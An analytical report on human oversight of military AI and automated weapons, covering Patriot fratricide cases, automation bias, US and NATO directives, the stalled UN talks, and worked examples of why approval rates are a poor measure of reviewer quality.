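The officials gave the number of training initiatives but no evidence of their effect on crews. The Navy could test this effect by making IFF fail without warning during exercises and counting how many crews notice, how many fire on friendly aircraft, and how many let real missiles through because they have become too cautious. Without the last count, a fleet that had only become slower to shoot would look better calibrated.

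### Robotics technicians

The Army's special operations forces have tried placing robotics experts alongside commanders. On 2 October 2026, ten warrant officers, who are technical specialists, became the Army's first robotics technicians (job code 390A). Lawrence (2026), in *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators*, reports that they spent 19 weeks writing code, building AI skills and working with drones, ground vehicles and electronic warfare equipment. They also had to build drones that can navigate without GPS or radio signals (Fletcher, 2026, *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*).

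The technicians will advise commanders of brigades and similar-sized groups. Michael Updike, who designed the program, told Lawrence there was "a gap in understanding" at those levels about how to use robots in operations. The Army made this a separate job because members of Special Forces teams already had too much to master. A senior warrant officer said it could not be "an additional hat" for a team member.

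A full-time specialist is a sensible way to handle frequent updates, because keeping up with them is part of the job. Someone who has built and repaired drones should also know much about how they fail, and could warn a commander that a particular model will be unreliable in tomorrow's weather or jamming. The Ukrainian soldiers who judged ground robots model by model had to learn how they fail by losing them.

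The technicians may have less influence on the soldiers who operate the machines. A brigade has thousands of soldiers, and the errors at Patriot's screens and in *Gettysburg*'s combat information center happened within minutes, too fast for anyone to consult an adviser elsewhere. Officials also expect the technicians to help move robots from experiments into regular use. If the Army judges them by how many robots their units use, they will have little incentive to tell a commander to leave one behind.

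A related 18-week course, open to soldiers from across Army special operations, ends with two weeks of exercises against an opponent who is free to choose tactics. Wasickanin (2026) writes in *Forging Overmatch*, an Army release, that the instructors revise the lessons as software and tactics change. An opponent who jams and deceives the students' robots can produce unscripted surprises like those the Defense Science Board wanted for Patriot. But Hawley, Mares and Giammanco thought trainers could overdo this kind of free play. A student might meet a certain failure only once, in the middle of a fight, or not at all, so instructors would still need to repeat important failures one at a time.

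The job is still a pilot program in special operations, though General Christopher LaNeve, the Army's acting chief of staff, said the service was "scaling this across the Army". Neither the Army nor the press has yet reported whether units with technicians make better decisions about when to use their robots. It is too early to expect an answer from ten graduates, but now is a good time to start measuring, because most brigades don't have a technician and could serve as a comparison.

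### Experiments with units in 2026

In August 2026, soldiers at Fort Bragg tested uncrewed systems for breaching obstacles, in an experiment called Project Sandhills 2.0. They flew the Bumblebee V2 drone, and the project also included autonomous trucks, drone swarms and mine detectors. Oliverio (2026) reports in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* that a turret for shooting down drones required a person to authorise its weapon.

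The soldiers and manufacturers collected feedback to guide future equipment. That feedback may lead to better machines, but it doesn't show whether the soldiers trusted the present ones too much or too little. The Army could find out at little cost at the same events by having soldiers write down before each run how likely they think the machine is to succeed, then showing them how their predictions compared with the results. A soldier who gave a mine detector a 90% chance on each of ten runs and saw it fail on five would have evidence of trusting it too much. The Army could try this in early 2027, when it plans to assess a unit equipped with autonomous breaching vehicles.

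### What official guidance asks of people

The skills armies need are changing as machines do more. An article from the Modern War Institute argues that soldiers are moving from flying individual drones to supervising autonomous systems and validating AI recommendations. It also argues that the Army is now limited more by its ability to develop people for this work than by soldiers' flying skills. Official guidance mentions the need in general terms.

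The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also makes the services responsible for training that helps both groups understand what a system can and can't do in realistic conditions. JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, puts into practice five ethical principles, one of which requires AI systems and their outputs to be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals". NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use call for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

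These texts should help, because an operator who understands a system's limits is more likely to know when to doubt it. But all three rely on the word "appropriate", and the quoted passages leave others to decide how much judgement or understanding is enough. Rules that cover everything from translation software to missiles have to be somewhat vague. A commander still needs a standard for the particular system, such as the share of planted errors a crew must catch, and the share of correct outputs it must accept, before going on duty.

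For about 20 years, Hawley writes, air-defence systems such as Patriot had to operate under "positive human control", but nobody clearly defined the term, and officials said they met the requirement even when it meant little more than "having a warm body" at the control station. In 2006, Hawley and his colleagues proposed a stricter definition, under which decisions to fire or hold fire should come from conscious problem-solving and not from uncritical acceptance of the computer's recommendation. An examiner could test a crew against that definition by giving it a wrong recommendation and seeing how the crew responds.

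## What the evidence means for human oversight of military AI

### What US rules require

The main US rule on human control of weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The directive allows such weapons if officials approve them, so a commander can exercise the required judgement beforehand by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on.

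Much depends on how carefully officials approve these weapons. According to the Pentagon's summary of the directive, a weapon must be shown to perform suitably and reliably under realistic conditions. But Human Rights Watch (2023), which considered the directive inadequate, cited a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the directive's senior-level review.

President Trump ordered an update on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. It calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that respect the chain of command, but gives no instruction about the wording on human judgement. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text seems to be the latest available. It is unclear whether the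 department met the deadline.

A week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how the update would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that begin with an AI targeting recommendation. The directive governs weapons, but a decision aid such as Maven only recommends what to attack. The House Armed Services Committee wants to extend the directive to mission planning. An analyst called this a "big change" in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, published by Air & Space Forces Magazine. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system.

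The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to make "appropriate" more specific. Its June draft of the annual defence bill would require weapons that people can supervise, stop and control manually, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The weapons would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. An inspector could check for a stop control or a record much more easily than for an appropriate level of judgement. But an operator could still fail to notice mistakes made by a weapon with all these features. The final law may differ from the draft.

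### Where the UN talks stand

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular types of arms. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate binding rules. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but the treaty's 128 members decide by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

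Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia also refused to accept the word "negotiate". The members settled on asking a group of government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, so this forum is unlikely to produce a binding rule before 2029. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

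The phrase "meaningful human control" could prove as open to interpretation as "appropriate". The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes a promise in British doctrine of meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement". Negotiators could agree on the phrase and still disagree about what a person must do.

A treaty might also miss many of the systems that have caused concern. The UN guidance that JURIST cites defines autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Lavender would fall outside this definition because an officer approved each target, even if he spent only 20 seconds on it. If a treaty banned autonomous weapons but set no standard for human approval, a government could comply by adding a button for someone to approve each target. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an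 Overhaul*, notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of policy.

### "Positive human control" in practice

A vague standard for human control can achieve little. US law required "positive human control" of systems such as Patriot, but Hawley found that the requirement had little effect on how the Army developed or used them, and that officials were satisfied with a "warm body" at the console.

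An inspector can quickly confirm that someone is sitting at the screen, but needs a test to find out whether that person would notice a false missile track. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated. On that view, a Patriot battery could meet a legal requirement for human control one month and fail it the next, with the same equipment, because experienced soldiers had moved to other jobs.

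### When approval is a safeguard

Requiring a person's approval can stop a mistake only if that person can recognise it, has time to do so and is free to refuse. The captain of *Gettysburg* did not recognise his mistake, the soldiers who shot down Lieutenant White believed they had only seconds, and the officers who reviewed Lavender's targets described pressure to approve them.

An officer needs more than a reject button to be free to refuse a target. An officer who approves a wrong target shares the blame with the analyst, the commander and the software's developers, but one who rejects a correct target may have to explain alone why an enemy escaped. If approving takes one click and rejecting takes a written justification, the software adds to the pressure to approve.

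In a hypothetical case, reviewers have evidence that would expose 80% of a system's errors. They have time to examine it for half of those errors, and when they find a problem, they refuse to go ahead three times in four. They therefore stop 30% of all errors (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75). Perfect evidence would raise that only to 37.5%, while enough time in every case would double it to 60%. An army that responds to every mistake with more training could miss a larger problem, such as too little time for review.

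The approver also needs to be able to call off an attack after approving it. If a drone pilot's link fails after target selection, the pilot cannot stop the attack when a civilian arrives a moment later, however careful the original decision was.

### What approval rates conceal

In a hypothetical example, software makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 right and 100 wrong, and three teams review the same list. Team A catches 10% of the errors and rejects 10% of the correct recommendations. Team B catches 70% of the errors and rejects about 3% of the correct recommendations. Team C also catches 70% of the errors but rejects 30% of the correct recommendations.

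| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 90 | 30 | 270 |
| Correct recommendations approved | 810 | 870 | 630 |
| Approval rate | 90% | 90% | 66% |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 10% | 3.3% | 4.5% |

Team A's review has not made the strikes any more accurate, because 10% of what it approves is wrong, the same share as in the original list. Team B approves a third as many errors and rejects fewer correct recommendations. A commander who saw only the approval rates would think the two teams were equally careful.

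Team C stops no more errors than Team B and rejects 240 more correct recommendations, so its low approval rate is not evidence of better oversight. A team that rejected 34% of the list at random would have the same approval rate as Team C but would stop only 34 errors.

Whether Team C is better than Team A depends on what the software recommends. Team C rejects three additional correct recommendations for every additional error it stops. That is a good trade for planned strikes on buildings, which can usually wait for a second check, but if the software were identifying incoming missiles, Team C would let 270 of them through.

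Even good reviewers can't make up for an unlimited increase in pace. If faster software gave Team B 10,000 recommendations of the same quality, the team would approve 300 wrong ones even if it maintained its standard, more than three times as many as Team A approved from the shorter list.

### The case against requiring approval

People make terrible mistakes even when software has not misled them. The crew of *Vincennes* misreported an airliner that Aegis had tracked correctly, and American pilots shot down two US Army helicopters in 1994 after checking them visually. If a machine is more accurate than the people who check it, their checks may lead to more errors.

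Suppose an air-defence system labels 1,000 objects as missiles, but ten of them are friendly aircraft. If the crew catches half of these errors but also rejects 5% of the correct labels, it saves five aircraft and lets about 50 missiles through. The crew would probably have saved more lives by leaving the system alone, unless the missiles were aimed at empty ground.

Approval also takes time that a crew may not have. If 20 missiles will arrive within a minute and the crew needs ten seconds to approve each shot, it can approve only six. Despite his criticism of Patriot, Hawley accepts that large missile attacks require a high level of automation. He warns that operators who trust a system too little may supervise it too closely and withhold the autonomy it needs.

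These are strong arguments against requiring a person to approve every shot at a missile. But they depend on the system being accurate in the conditions where the army uses it. Patriot was not accurate in the conditions of 2003, when false tracks were common and friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles. The arguments are also much weaker for planned strikes, which usually leave time for review.

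### Where to put the human decision

Requiring a human decision for each strike makes most sense when the attacker has time. It also keeps one person answerable for the strike, which some people consider essential even if software makes fewer mistakes. But it works only if the army limits its strikes to the number that reviewers can examine properly. Thirty analysts who work ten hours a day and spend half an hour on each target can review 600 targets a day. If the army approves 2,000 a day with the same staff, most of the protection is lost even though a person still signs off on each strike.

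Higher-level supervision suits missile defence better. A commander chooses the kind of target, the area and the period, and the system then fires by itself unless someone stops it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that automation bias and short decision times turn such oversight into "rubber-stamping". The group campaigns on AI policy, but Patriot's history supports its concern. Hawley calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation".

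If he is right, supervision should rely less on a last-second veto and more on the earlier decision to switch on automatic fire. A commander can often take hours over that decision, knowing how many friendly aircraft will be in the area and whether the identification equipment works. The commander also needs to decide in advance when the crew should switch automatic fire off again, such as when they lose contact with headquarters.

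A stricter approach is to limit where and when a system may operate. During a missile attack, an army could close a block of airspace to its own pilots, so that Patriot would operate in skies as empty as those Safeguard was built for. Gallego lists geographic limits among the safeguards in the current directive. Such limits do not depend on anyone spotting an error within seconds, but they fail if a lost pilot or a civilian enters the area. If only policy prevents a weapon from operating autonomously, a government can also remove that limit with an order.

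Suppliers have tried to impose limits too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its models. The Congressional Research Service quotes him as saying that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". But Trump's memorandum directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Lasting limits on American weapons will therefore have to come mostly from Congress and the military.

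An army can use different arrangements for different tasks. It could require a careful decision for each planned strike and still let Patriot fire automatically at a missile salvo in closed airspace. The cases support this mixture more than a single rule, because the two tasks differ so much in the time available and the harm a wrong refusal would do.

### Measures that would test oversight

Any of these arrangements needs evidence that the people involved can do their part. Logging overrides is an easy way to begin. Researchers did this with military aviators in a simulator, but the Patriot battalion's recorders were not working on the night White died. The target-selection records in the Senate committee's draft would help investigators see why a system chose a target, but not what the reviewer looked at before approving it. Someone would also have to find out later which recommendations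 were wrong, because otherwise the log would show little more than how often reviewers approved them.

Planting known errors avoids the wait, because the organisers already know the answers. Twenty planted errors would be enough to tell Team A from Team B. Team A would catch two on average and Team B 14, and Team A would catch seven or more in only about one in 400 tests. Distinguishing a team that catches 60% of errors from one that catches 70% would take about 350 planted errors for each team.

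Patriot trainers have trained crews on incidents like those of 2003, and experimenters have given volunteers deliberately wrong advice, but no army seems to have said publicly that it plants errors among real targeting recommendations. This would be riskier than in a simulator, since the software would have to withdraw every planted target before anyone could attack it. The errors would also have to be realistic, because a reviewer who rejects a hospital with a red cross on its roof might still approve a school that old records list as part of a naval base.

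Displaying equipment faults could have helped the crew of *Gettysburg*, but warnings alone may not be enough. If CNN's sources are right, officials ignored repeated alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike. A stronger safeguard would block approval until a named person had checked the intelligence or recorded a reason for going ahead. Such a block could be fatal for a ship under missile attack, so it belongs in strike planning.

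The Army tested Patriot's crews and software together in 2006, but those who wanted the new software mostly ignored the crews' poor results. A better rule would count the crew's mistakes as the weapon's mistakes and keep the system out of automatic mode until crew and weapon both met the standard. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. But the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. Trump's memorandum ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, but it does not specify whether they must cover the people who use the AI.

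Governments have been inconsistent about publishing inquiries. Britain published a summary of its findings on the Tornado the year after the shootdown, but the Pentagon was still withholding its findings on Minab in late November. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they reveal faults before anyone dies. In 2003, a shared record could have warned the Patriot units in Kuwait about the false tracks seen in Jordan.

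A repository helps only if soldiers report their own close calls, and a Patriot officer who expects a reprimand for nearly shooting down a friendly jet has little reason to report it. Hawley cites aircraft carrier flight decks, nuclear submarines and air traffic control as organisations that handle the unexpected well because their staff stay alert to small errors. He adds that several had to build separate cultures that often put them at odds with their parent organisations.

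Secrecy is sometimes justified. Gallego asked whether adversaries might manipulate American systems into causing friendly fire, and a detailed public account of what causes a radar to misidentify an aircraft as a missile could help them do it. The military could share those details confidentially with crews and allies, and publish how many planted errors its reviewers caught and how many correct recommendations they rejected.
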